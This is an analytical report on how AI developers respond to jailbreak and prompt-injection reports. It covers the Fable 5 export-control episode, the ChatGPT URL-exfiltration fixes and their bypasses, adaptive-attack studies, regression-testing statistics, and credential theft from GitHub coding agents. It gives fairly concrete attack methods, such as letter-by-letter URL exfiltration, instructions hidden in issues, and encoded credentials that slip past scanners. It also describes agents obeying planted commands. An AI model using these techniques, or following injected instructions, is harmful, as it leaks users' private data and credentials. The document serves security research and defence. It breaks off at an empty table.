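Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives Anthropic's version of Friday's events, from a source at the company. The government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it didn't explain. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m.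 it had shut off both models for everyone.

The directive came no more than three business days after the launch. For ordinary vulnerabilities, CISA advises allowing a company about that long just to respond to a report.

### Whether Anthropic could have acted sooner

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, blamed Anthropic for the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported that Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". CNAS also writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix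 the jailbreak and disable access.

Anthropic denied that there was much to fix. In its June 12 statement, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a report it believed was behind the directive and found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic didn't think this justified recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

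These accounts agree that Anthropic left the bypass open on Friday but differ on whether it was serious enough to need an urgent fix. CNAS wrote on June 26 that the exact severity "remains contested".

Even if the bypass was serious, 90 minutes was not enough time to retrain a classifier. Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days later. In the meantime, Anthropic might have been able to block nearly all cybersecurity requests, as it had done with biology requests at launch. That would have heavily restricted a model that people use for programming, but much less than taking it offline.

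CNAS wants the government to match its response to the severity of a jailbreak. The options include patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, checking users' identities, and cutting off public access. CNAS also suggests helping likely targets strengthen their own security, which could reduce the harm even if the jailbreak still works.

Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock. Amazon's finding probably wouldn't qualify for that class under Anthropic's draft severity scale, which rates a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new as informational.

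### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Mythos 5 returned first for a set of US organizations, after the government approved this on June 26. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1.

By then Anthropic had tested weaker models, such as Opus 4.8, and they had found the same vulnerabilities. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found them too. Every model tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's technique had unlocked only routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

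Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, who could have disputed it. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment supports the safeguards in general but doesn't establish how severe this bypass was.

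CNAS made its remark about severity four days before Anthropic published the test results. The public evidence now favors Anthropic on Amazon's technique. But Axios reported that at least five other companies had also called administration officials, and CNAS mentions jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies. The published tests don't cover any other techniques these companies may have found.

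The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Monitoring adds further protection. If 1% of attempts got through, an attacker would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, and nearly all of them would trigger the classifier.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had predicted this kind of drawback after Anthropic showed her the Amazon report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would only weaken the model for defense. Anthropic did block the technique, so her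 first claim looks too strong if it refers only to that technique. Her second was at least partly right, because a programmer who wants to repair code needs the model to notice what is wrong with it.

The block may also achieve less than readers would expect from the 99% figure. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, someone who tries Amazon's technique may still get much the same answer. In that case, the classifier blocked more harmless requests without adding much safety, although it may have helped to end the export controls.

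Suspending Fable 5 may not have done much to stop attackers. After the model returned, Luta Security argued that the controls did nothing to slow attackers who had open-weight and foreign models, and that other leading models would find the same bugs. Withdrawing a model protects people best when attackers can't easily get the same capabilities elsewhere.

### Further training of the model

A classifier can stop a request from reaching the model, but the model would still give the same answer if the request got through. To change the answer, the developer has to train the model further. For the email report, the training emails would have to include both planted commands and ordinary requests that the assistant should carry out.

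Training a model to fix a reported problem can also change its answers to unrelated requests, so the developer has to repeat its safety and capability tests before releasing the new version. Combining many fixes in one version will usually take less work than repeating the tests for each report. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 by September, so a fix in the weights for a problem reported just after the first launch might have taken about three months to arrive.

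An improvement to the model itself can reach products with different system prompts and harnesses, including those that other businesses build, but only once those products switch to the new version. A company that has tested its product carefully with the old model may be in no hurry to switch, and its users keep the flaw until it does.

Further training makes the most sense for a problem that appears in many products, such as a general tendency to follow instructions in strangers' emails. It is a poor response to a report that an assistant is leaking private mail now, unless the developer also narrows the assistant's permissions.

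### Changes to the documentation

A developer can also accept that a report is accurate and change only the documentation. For example, the email assistant's help page might advise people not to connect a mailbox that contains confidential mail. The developer could publish this in an afternoon without breaking any features.

The warning prevents harm only if users read it and can act on it. It may be enough for a business that is deciding whether to give an assistant access to its mail. It helps much less once someone has connected a mailbox, because they can't tell before asking for a summary which messages contain a planted command. The researcher may also lose a reward, as Microsoft's Copilot terms allow.

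Documentation can be more useful alongside a technical fix. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published its four categories of cybersecurity requests with a detailed list of examples. Researchers can now predict that Anthropic won't consider it a serious bypass if they get Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The list describes Anthropic's current intentions, and the company says the classifiers may change as it gets feedback and sees how they behave in use.

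### Delayed releases

If a developer isn't confident in a model's safeguards before launch, it can delay the release while it improves them. The delay protects the public from flaws in the new model, including ones nobody has reported yet. It also avoids a disruption like the one in June, when customers lost a model they had just started to use. But delaying a release does nothing about flaws in models that are already available.

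In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on what developers do, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

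Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. CyberScoop treats this delay and the release pause as the same decision, but the delay applies to pretraining, not release. The release pause is closer to fixing a jailbreak, because it gives Anthropic time to improve the filters that a jailbreak has to get past.

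Delays hurt a company with close competitors. Speaking about the pretraining delay, Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Delaying the sale of a finished model presumably hurts the company at least as much per week. In June, Anthropic had avoided a delay of weeks or months by launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A broad block can replace a delay only if the classifier reliably detects dangerous requests, even disguised ones. If it doesn't, blocking more subjects will frustrate ordinary users without stopping a skilled attacker.

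## Do fixes to model behavior last?

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical email assistant has trained the model to ignore planted commands, and the researcher's message no longer makes it forward mail. The flaw can still return, which engineers call a regression. An attacker may find a variant of the message that gets around the fix, or a later version of the model or its system prompt may undo it. A business that builds on the model may also weaken the fix by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the business's own examples. Public evidence is plentiful on variants, more limited on updates, and very sparse on how fine-tuning affects a particular fix.

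Fixes to ordinary code fail too. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, found that published exploits still worked on the versions listed as patched in 94 security advisories. Some of these advisories may just name the wrong version, but two packages, each with more than 500,000 downloads a week, were still vulnerable in their latest release. An engineer can usually catch this kind of failure by running the exploit once, but running an old attack once on a model shows very little about whether the fix worked.

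### A ChatGPT leak and its fixes

A leak in ChatGPT has an unusually long public history of fixes and bypasses. As in the Claude leak described earlier, an attacker's text gets the model to put private details into a web address and open it.

Johann Rehberger, who later found the attack on Claude Code's auto mode, reported this problem to OpenAI in early 2023. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, OpenAI had little interest in fixing it. OpenAI added a check on web addresses in December 2023. Rehberger found ways past the check and presented some of them at a conference in 2024. OpenAI also left the check out of some of its apps, including those for macOS and iOS. The security company Tenable (2025) reported another bypass in December 2024 and published it before OpenAI had deployed a fix.

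Another security company, Radware (2025), reported a version called ShadowLeak to OpenAI on June 18, 2025. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to go through the inbox, the agent added private details to a web address and opened it from OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI fixed this by early August, according to Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent*, and told Radware about the fix on September 3. Radware published its findings on September 18.

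ChatGPT would now open an address only exactly as it had received it. Eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a way around this rule. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the attacker supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, so ChatGPT could spell out the private text by opening them in order, without breaking the rule. OpenAI fixed the problem on December 16, 81 days after the report, and Radware (2026) announced it on January 8.

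The fix blocked the way ShadowLeak built its address, but an attacker didn't need to build one. Rehberger had described the letter-by-letter trick in 2023, so OpenAI could have tested the fix against it before shipping. Much the same trick worked on Claude's web_fetch tool in July 2026, six months after Radware published it.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, published on January 28, 2026, describes a stricter rule. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a web crawler with no access to users' conversations has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent has to try a different site, or the user sees a warning. This stops an attacker from using addresses made up for the attack. But Embrace The Red points out that a large blog probably has 36 pages in the index, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. Rehberger suggests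 stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to spell anything with a repeated letter.

These fixes have made the leak slower and harder to exploit. A single ShadowLeak request could carry a name and address together, but an attacker with only 36 usable pages gets one character per request. A 16-digit card number therefore takes 16 requests, though an eight-character password still takes only eight.

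Attackers can also look for an outgoing channel that the address check doesn't cover. In February 2026 OpenAI closed a different outgoing channel found by the security company Check Point (The Hacker News, 2026). By November it had also patched a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview that let chats leak even in Lockdown Mode (The Hacker News, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). An engineer would probably file these as new flaws, since different code let the data out.

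Variants of a jailbreak can get around its fix too. The British startup Mindgard found a prompt that made ChatGPT produce violent images, and OpenAI added safeguards against it. Mindgard then said it had got past them with minimal changes to the wording, according to InternetUA's *Достатньо одного промпту* (2026), a second-hand account in Ukrainian.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

The ChatGPT history covers one leak in one product. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test, in which a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack that nobody had adapted to the defense.

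Nasr and colleagues chose an attack to suit each defense and used its failures to improve it. In one method, a language model proposed an attack, received a score, and was trained further on the results. Another method kept the most promising wordings and varied them. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

| What the defense does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
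|---|---|
| Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Adds a specially optimized safety prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model to resist injections in agent tasks | 96% |
| Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Over 90% for three detectors, 71% for a fourth |
| Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

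Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defenses in the first row and 2% of the time against the injection training. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants between them succeeded in all of them.

These rates don't predict what an ordinary attacker would achieve. The attackers had ample computing power, and some could see how confident the detector was, which a company wouldn't normally show its customers. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could break each defense and didn't measure the resources this would take. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

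Developers often check a fix by rerunning the reported prompt along with a library of older ones, but the results cast doubt on this method. Such a test can show that a known attack has come back but not that the fix will stop the next variant, and the developer may even have trained the model on the same library. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can never prove a defense robust, and that the most an evaluator can do is try hard to break it and fail.

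### Blocking a class from a few examples

There is also evidence that a fix can stop attacks the developer hasn't seen. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block a jailbreaking strategy after seeing only a few examples of it. They used six strategies, such as hiding a request in a cipher or leading up to it over several messages. For each strategy, a language model wrote 1,000 attempts in the style of the observed examples but with other harmful goals. The researchers then trained a classifier on these attempts and on harmless requests.

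Given one example of each attack strategy, the best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. A method that filtered text patterns also did well on the original strategies, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the variants, as would be expected if it matched the wording of the attacks rather than the underlying idea.

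Peng and colleagues tested something different from Nasr and colleagues, so their results do not necessarily conflict. They chose their variants in advance and did not search for a wording that would beat the retrained classifier. One variant, for example, used Morse code where the observed attack had used another cipher. A persistent attacker could also still succeed after a 15-fold reduction in the success rate. If a variant worked 60% of the time before the fix, it would still work 4% of the time afterward, and an attacker would need 74 independent tries for a 95% chance of success.

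Rapid response therefore makes most sense as a repeated process, in which attackers have to keep finding new strategies and the developer needs to catch only one example of each. This depends on the developer noticing successful jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues assumed that developers could do so afterward, but that is harder when the attacker has no reason to report them.

The models in that study are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5 blocks its target technique in over 99% of cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They also mention research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A developer could fix all of those and still face many new ones.

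OpenAI has tried to find new prompt injection attacks before outsiders do. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that targets the agent in the Atlas browser. OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning that rewarded successful injections. The attacker can try an attack in a simulator, read the agent's private reasoning as well as its actions, and revise the attack before the real attempt. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage.

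In one test, the attacker planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent on the attacks that worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. Nasr and colleagues recommend something close to this, because they found that training against a fixed set of attacks didn't carry over to new ones. In earlier research on image recognition, training produced meaningful resistance only when researchers generated new attacks during training, and only to the kinds of attack it included.

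OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. But the company didn't publish success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the new version helped.

### After a model update

A fix trained into one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next. If the next version starts from a newly pretrained model, the team has to include the training examples for the fix again, and those examples may work less well alongside everything else the model is learning. A fix in the system prompt disappears if someone rewrites the prompt and leaves it out.

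A new model may be more or less likely than its predecessor to give harmful answers to the same prompts. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had 26 professional testers write 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. They sent the prompts to four models and later to those models' successors, and people rated the harm in each answer. The attack success rate rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell for Mistral's Pixtral models and Alibaba's Qwen models.

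Claude was still the least harmful of the four model families in both rounds. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright far less often, so some of the increase may be a side effect of making them more willing to answer. If so, a developer could make an old jailbreak work again while addressing complaints about excessive refusals.

*PandaGuard* (2025) also found no steady improvement across generations and noted that Qwen3 models can do worse than the older Qwen2.5. By contrast, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behavior on a test of responses to toxic language differed less between generations of one model family than between families. The refusal rate rose from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B, and unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. On the *INFUSE* benchmark, resistance to injection improved between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

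All of these studies compare averages over many prompts, and an average can improve while one repaired flaw comes back. None of them retests later versions for a flaw that a developer said it had fixed. They also compare models released months or years apart, so they can't show what happens when a developer edits a system prompt or replaces a classifier without changing the model's name. Developers are in the best position to study this because they know what they fixed and when.

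### After a customer's fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may weaken a trained fix because it changes the weights the fix depends on. Suppose a shop fine-tunes the email assistant's model on thousands of examples in which it promptly does what customers ask in their messages. Even though none of the examples is malicious, the model may become more likely to obey a planted command. The developer's tests wouldn't reveal this because they run on the developer's version, not the shop's.

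The public record is thinnest on whether fixes last. Ford and colleagues cite 2025 work by Xie and colleagues suggesting that safety may not improve steadily across training updates or fine-tuning. That work concerns safety in general and doesn't establish how often a customer's fine-tuning brings back a particular flaw that the developer has fixed.

Fixes outside the model's weights should survive fine-tuning better than fixes to the weights themselves. If the developer hosts the fine-tuned model, it can keep its safety classifier and permission rules in place however the customer trains the model. A customer who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier.

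The shop could also rerun the developer's tests after fine-tuning. But those tests contain working attacks, and a developer may not want to give them to every customer. Instead, the developer could run the tests on the fine-tuned copy and share only the results with the customer.

### How a regression test works

A regression test for behavior starts with a report that the team has closed. The team keeps the original attack and adds reworded versions and different settings, such as several mailboxes. It also includes harmless requests that look similar, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test containing only attacks. Engineers run each case many times on every new version of the model and compare the success rates with the previous version's.

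Suppose the attack fails in all 300 tries. If its true success rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. When every try fails, dividing three by the number of tries gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

| Tries without a success | Upper limit on the success rate, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least 1 success in 100 new tries at that limit |
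|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The 63% in the table is the chance that an attack with a 1% success rate works at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attack that passes a fairly demanding test could still give an attacker with that many tries a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once.

Detecting that a fix has weakened takes even more tries. If an update doubles an attack's success rate from 2% to 4%, the team needs roughly 1,100 tries on each version for an 80% chance of noticing, at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 closed reports, a 5% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms per release if nothing had changed. The team can rerun the flagged tests before investigating.

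Engineers can try some prompts more times than others. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests refusals with algorithms that choose the next prompt based on the results so far. One of its experiments used 100 harmful requests and a version of GPT-4o mini with random sampling turned on. This kind of method could save a lot of work when most of the old attacks clearly fail and only a few are in doubt.

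The team also needs a reliable way to count successful attacks. If an automatic judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, it will report about three successful attacks in 300 tries even if the fix is perfect. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can fool such judges, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Why attackers beat the calculation

The 63% figure is calculated as if every try had the same chance of success and the attacker learned nothing along the way, but real attackers keep the wording that works.

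Suppose there are 100 ways to word the planted email, and one works 90% of the time while the rest never work. A tester who picks wordings at random will measure a success rate of 0.9%. An attacker who tries each wording once has a 90% chance of finding the one that works. If the attacker then sends it to 1,000 people who each ask for a summary, about 900 of them will lose their mail, compared with about nine if every wording worked 0.9% of the time.

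Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) reports that a simple version of the attack worked about half the time, and that the success rate rose considerably when the researchers made the message sound urgent and the address look official. Hackread reports that they reached 100% after a long period of trial and error. Radware also sent OpenAI an improved version of another attack, ZombieAgent, with a 100% success rate, three days after first reporting it.

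A tester should therefore look closely at any success, however rare. If one try in 300 succeeds, the tester can run its wording another 50 times. If 45 of those succeed, the fix has failed, even though the overall success rate in the first test was only 0.3%.

A long run of failed attacks is also evidence only about the kinds of attack that people tried. In June 2026 Willison described a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and make it leak a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. Dividing three by 6,000 gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate, but only for attackers like those who took part. Willison was impressed but still wouldn't use such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

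By the same shortcut, the 720 failed injections against Claude Code's auto mode support an estimated success rate below about 0.4%, but that limit doesn't apply to Rehberger's later attack, which worked differently.

### What "fixed" can mean

A developer can call an outgoing channel fixed in the usual sense once ordinary code has closed it. Calling the model's tendency to follow planted commands "fixed" can only mean that particular attacks succeed less often than a stated rate on one version of the model with one setup.

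For the email assistant, an honest closing note might read, "In version 4.2, the reported message and 50 rewordings caused no forwarding in 300 tries across 20 mailboxes. An automated attacker with 200 tries per mailbox succeeded in 3 of the 20. The assistant now asks before sending mail to a new address." A reader can tell that the reported attack probably no longer works, that a determined attacker can still fool the model, and that the user has a chance to stop the mail.

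OpenAI has moved toward this view of its own agents. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who will sometimes fall for a lie, and whose employer therefore limits the refunds the worker can give. It recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation does limited damage. Such a fix can hold even if the next variant fools the model, as long as the limit covers every route the attacker could use, which the ChatGPT leak shows is difficult.

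The closing note also needs to specify when its result stops applying. A result for version 4.2 doesn't apply to version 4.3, a rewritten system prompt or a customer's fine-tuned copy until someone reruns the tests. Under CERT/CC's standard, a report closes when nobody has anything left to do, so the email report would stay open as long as the developer keeps updating the assistant.

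## How have developers answered reports about AI agents?

Developers rarely publish their replies to security reports, so outsiders learn about them mainly from researchers' accounts. According to these accounts, companies have usually changed something in response to reports about AI agents, sometimes within a week. They have been much less consistent about what they pay and whether they warn users.

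### Comment and Control

One attack worked against agents from three companies, which makes their replies easy to compare. It used GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. On a public project, almost anyone can open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a change. Some projects have GitHub automatically start an AI agent to sort each new issue or review each proposed change. The machine that runs the agent holds credentials, such as the key for using the model and a token for posting on GitHub.

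In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, the security researcher Aonan Guan (2026) describes how text on GitHub could make such agents give those credentials away. The attack's name plays on "command and control", the channel attackers use to direct computers they have taken over. Here GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen credentials, so the attacker doesn't need a server.

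Guan started with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. The tool copied each pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to run a command, and Claude posted the output as a "security finding". *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) says he reported the flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, which is in the critical range, and paid him $100.

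Anthropic also blocked the command that Guan had used to read the credentials and added a warning to the documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should only be used on trusted pull requests. Anthropic recommends that a maintainer approve each run for an outside contributor. This is sensible, since a maintainer would probably notice a title full of commands, but it means that the tool, which is meant to find dangerous code, shouldn't run on outsiders' code without approval.

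Guan considers the block weak because another common command gives the same information. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he said the attack still worked in principle with different text, although he hadn't tried a full bypass. He would rather give the tool only the commands it needs.

Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then tested other agents. They added a fake section of "trusted" content to an issue, and Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in a public comment. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added new warnings to the system prompt but left Gemini with the same tools. Gemini had already failed to follow the safety instructions in its prompt once, so adding more may not help much.

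The third agent was GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes a proposed fix when a programmer assigns it an issue. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, had given it three extra protections: a filter that withheld credentials from the commands it ran, a scanner that looked for credentials in outgoing code, and a firewall. The researchers hid instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so the person who assigned it saw only a harmless request. The filter didn't cover other programs on the same machine, so Copilot could read the credentials from them. Copilot encoded the credentials, so the scanner missed them, and then put them in a pull request. The firewall didn't block this because it has to allow traffic to GitHub.

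GitHub closed this report as "Informative". It said that the issue was known and posed no significant risk, but also that it couldn't reproduce it. A team that hasn't seen an attack work has little basis for deciding that it already knows the cause. Guan replied with code from Copilot, which showed that GitHub had built the filter to keep these credentials from the agent. This shifted the argument from whether a model might obey a stranger to the failure of a protection. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

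None of the three companies had issued a CVE or a public advisory when Guan published his findings in April 2026, and none answered Lyons's questions. Guan knew some users had set their projects to keep using a vulnerable version. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* points out that vulnerability scanners won't flag the problem without a CVE. The warning in Anthropic's documentation helps people setting up the tool, but those who set it up last year have no particular reason to reread the page.

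Fairly few projects may have been at risk. By default, GitHub withholds credentials when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project, so an attacker needed a project that had changed that setting. Guan acknowledges the default but says such projects exist.

### Three routes to the same credentials

Anthropic soon received more reports about credentials stored in environment variables, the settings an operating system gives a program when it starts. On GitHub, these often include keys and tokens. Guan had got Claude to list the variables with one command. In January 2026, another researcher reached them through Claude Code GitHub Actions, a related Anthropic tool that can also write code and label issues.

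The tool was supposed to respond only to people who could already change the project. RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the check let through every GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create. An attacker could use one to open an issue that hijacked Claude. The project containing the tool's own source code also used the tool, so an attacker could have altered that code for everyone who relied on it. RyotaK reported this on January 12, and Anthropic fixed the check on January 16.

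A second report took much longer to resolve. On January 17, RyotaK told Anthropic that its example configuration let any outsider start the agent. A month later, somebody exploited a similar mistake in the GitHub setup of Cline, another coding agent. From February to April, Anthropic made several rounds of changes while RyotaK found ways around them. Anthropic turned off a public summary that could reveal credentials, limited what Claude could do with GitHub's command-line program, and made the agent ignore issues edited after it started. It also removed credentials from the environment of any program Claude launched.

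That last change left a gap, which Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported on April 29. Claude Code's separate tool for reading files ran inside the main program, where the credentials remained. Anthropic blocked the tool from opening the sensitive files in version 2.1.128, released on May 5.

In each case, Anthropic blocked the reported method of attack, and somebody found another. Guan had compared blocking individual commands to whack-a-mole two weeks before Microsoft's report. Microsoft advises projects not to give an agent the combination of abilities that makes all these attacks possible. For example, an agent that reads untrusted text and can access secrets shouldn't also be able to change anything or communicate with the outside. This could prevent a leak even if the model follows an injected instruction, but it rules out some jobs people want these agents to do.

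The payments are hard to reconcile with the severity scores. Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for the bypasses, but it paid Guan only $100 for a finding rated 9.4. The scores may come from different versions of CVSS, but that would explain little of the gap. A more likely reason is that RyotaK broke a restriction that Anthropic had promised in its documentation, while Anthropic told Guan that the review tool wasn't designed to resist injection. RyotaK's attack also threatened Anthropic's own code.

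### Agent flaws with a CVE

Companies have issued CVEs for some attacks that begin with prompt injection. A well-known early example is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could email instructions to a user, and Copilot might follow them when the user later asked about something else. Private data could then leak through an image's URL. Aim Security reported this in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers by May. In June, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 with a severity of 9.3, although customers had nothing to install.

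The security company Novee tested coding agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were running on their own GitHub projects, and presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a malicious GitHub issue could make Claude Code run an attacker's code and steal credentials. Anthropic released several patches before it assigned CVE-2026-54316.

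The official CVE record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), describes a narrower problem, which is that Claude Code could open any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the user. Anyone can publish files there, and the site counts downloads. An attacker who hijacked the agent could therefore make it download particular files and work out private data from the counts. The record gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.0 and lists every version from 0.2.54 up to the fix in 2.1.163 as affected. GitLab's *Claude Code* (2026), which reproduces the advisory of June 17, adds that users with automatic updates already had the fix. Someone who read only the record would learn about one way data could leak and would probably not guess that researchers had run code on Anthropic's machines.

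Google's record leaves out even more. On April 24, nine days after Guan's post, Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI that credited Novee and another security company, Pillar Security. Google rated the problem 10.0, the maximum. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which covers two flaws. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted configuration files in a project folder, so a malicious file could run code. In one mode, it also ignored detailed limits on which commands it could use, so a prompt injection could make it run commands outside those limits. Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1 and warned that some customers' automated jobs would stop working properly until the customers changed their settings.

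The CVE record followed two months later, on June 24. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) gives the same fixed version and score as the advisory, but its description mentions only the malicious configuration file and leaves out the flaw in the advisory that needed a prompt injection. A security team reading the record would still know to update, but a researcher searching CVE descriptions for prompt injection would miss this case.

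Novee found that an attacker could leave instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would follow them in later stages of an automated job. Underhill writes that OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and documented the file as untrusted input. Other companies running similar jobs may still have the problem and have to learn about it from the documentation.

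Companies can fail to warn users about ordinary code flaws too. Guan found that a specially written web address could bypass the rules on which sites Claude Code's sandbox could contact. When he reported this on April 3, 2026, Anthropic marked it as a duplicate. The company told SecurityWeek that its own team had found the flaw and shipped a fix on March 31 (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*). Guan objected that the flaw had no CVE and that the release notes didn't mention it. An engineer could point to the faulty line of code, so the difficulty of describing a model's behavior can't explain why Anthropic didn't warn users. Another researcher's report about the same sandbox did get a CVE, but it was issued for a software library inside Claude Code that most users wouldn't know by name.

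### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, who found many of the ChatGPT leaks and bypasses, published a series about AI agents on his blog, Embrace The Red, in August 2025. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, and *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarizes the first 15. The classification below uses the titles in both lists and Rehberger's disclosure note for the ChatGPT post.

| Outcome | Posts | Reason for the classification |
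|---|---|---|
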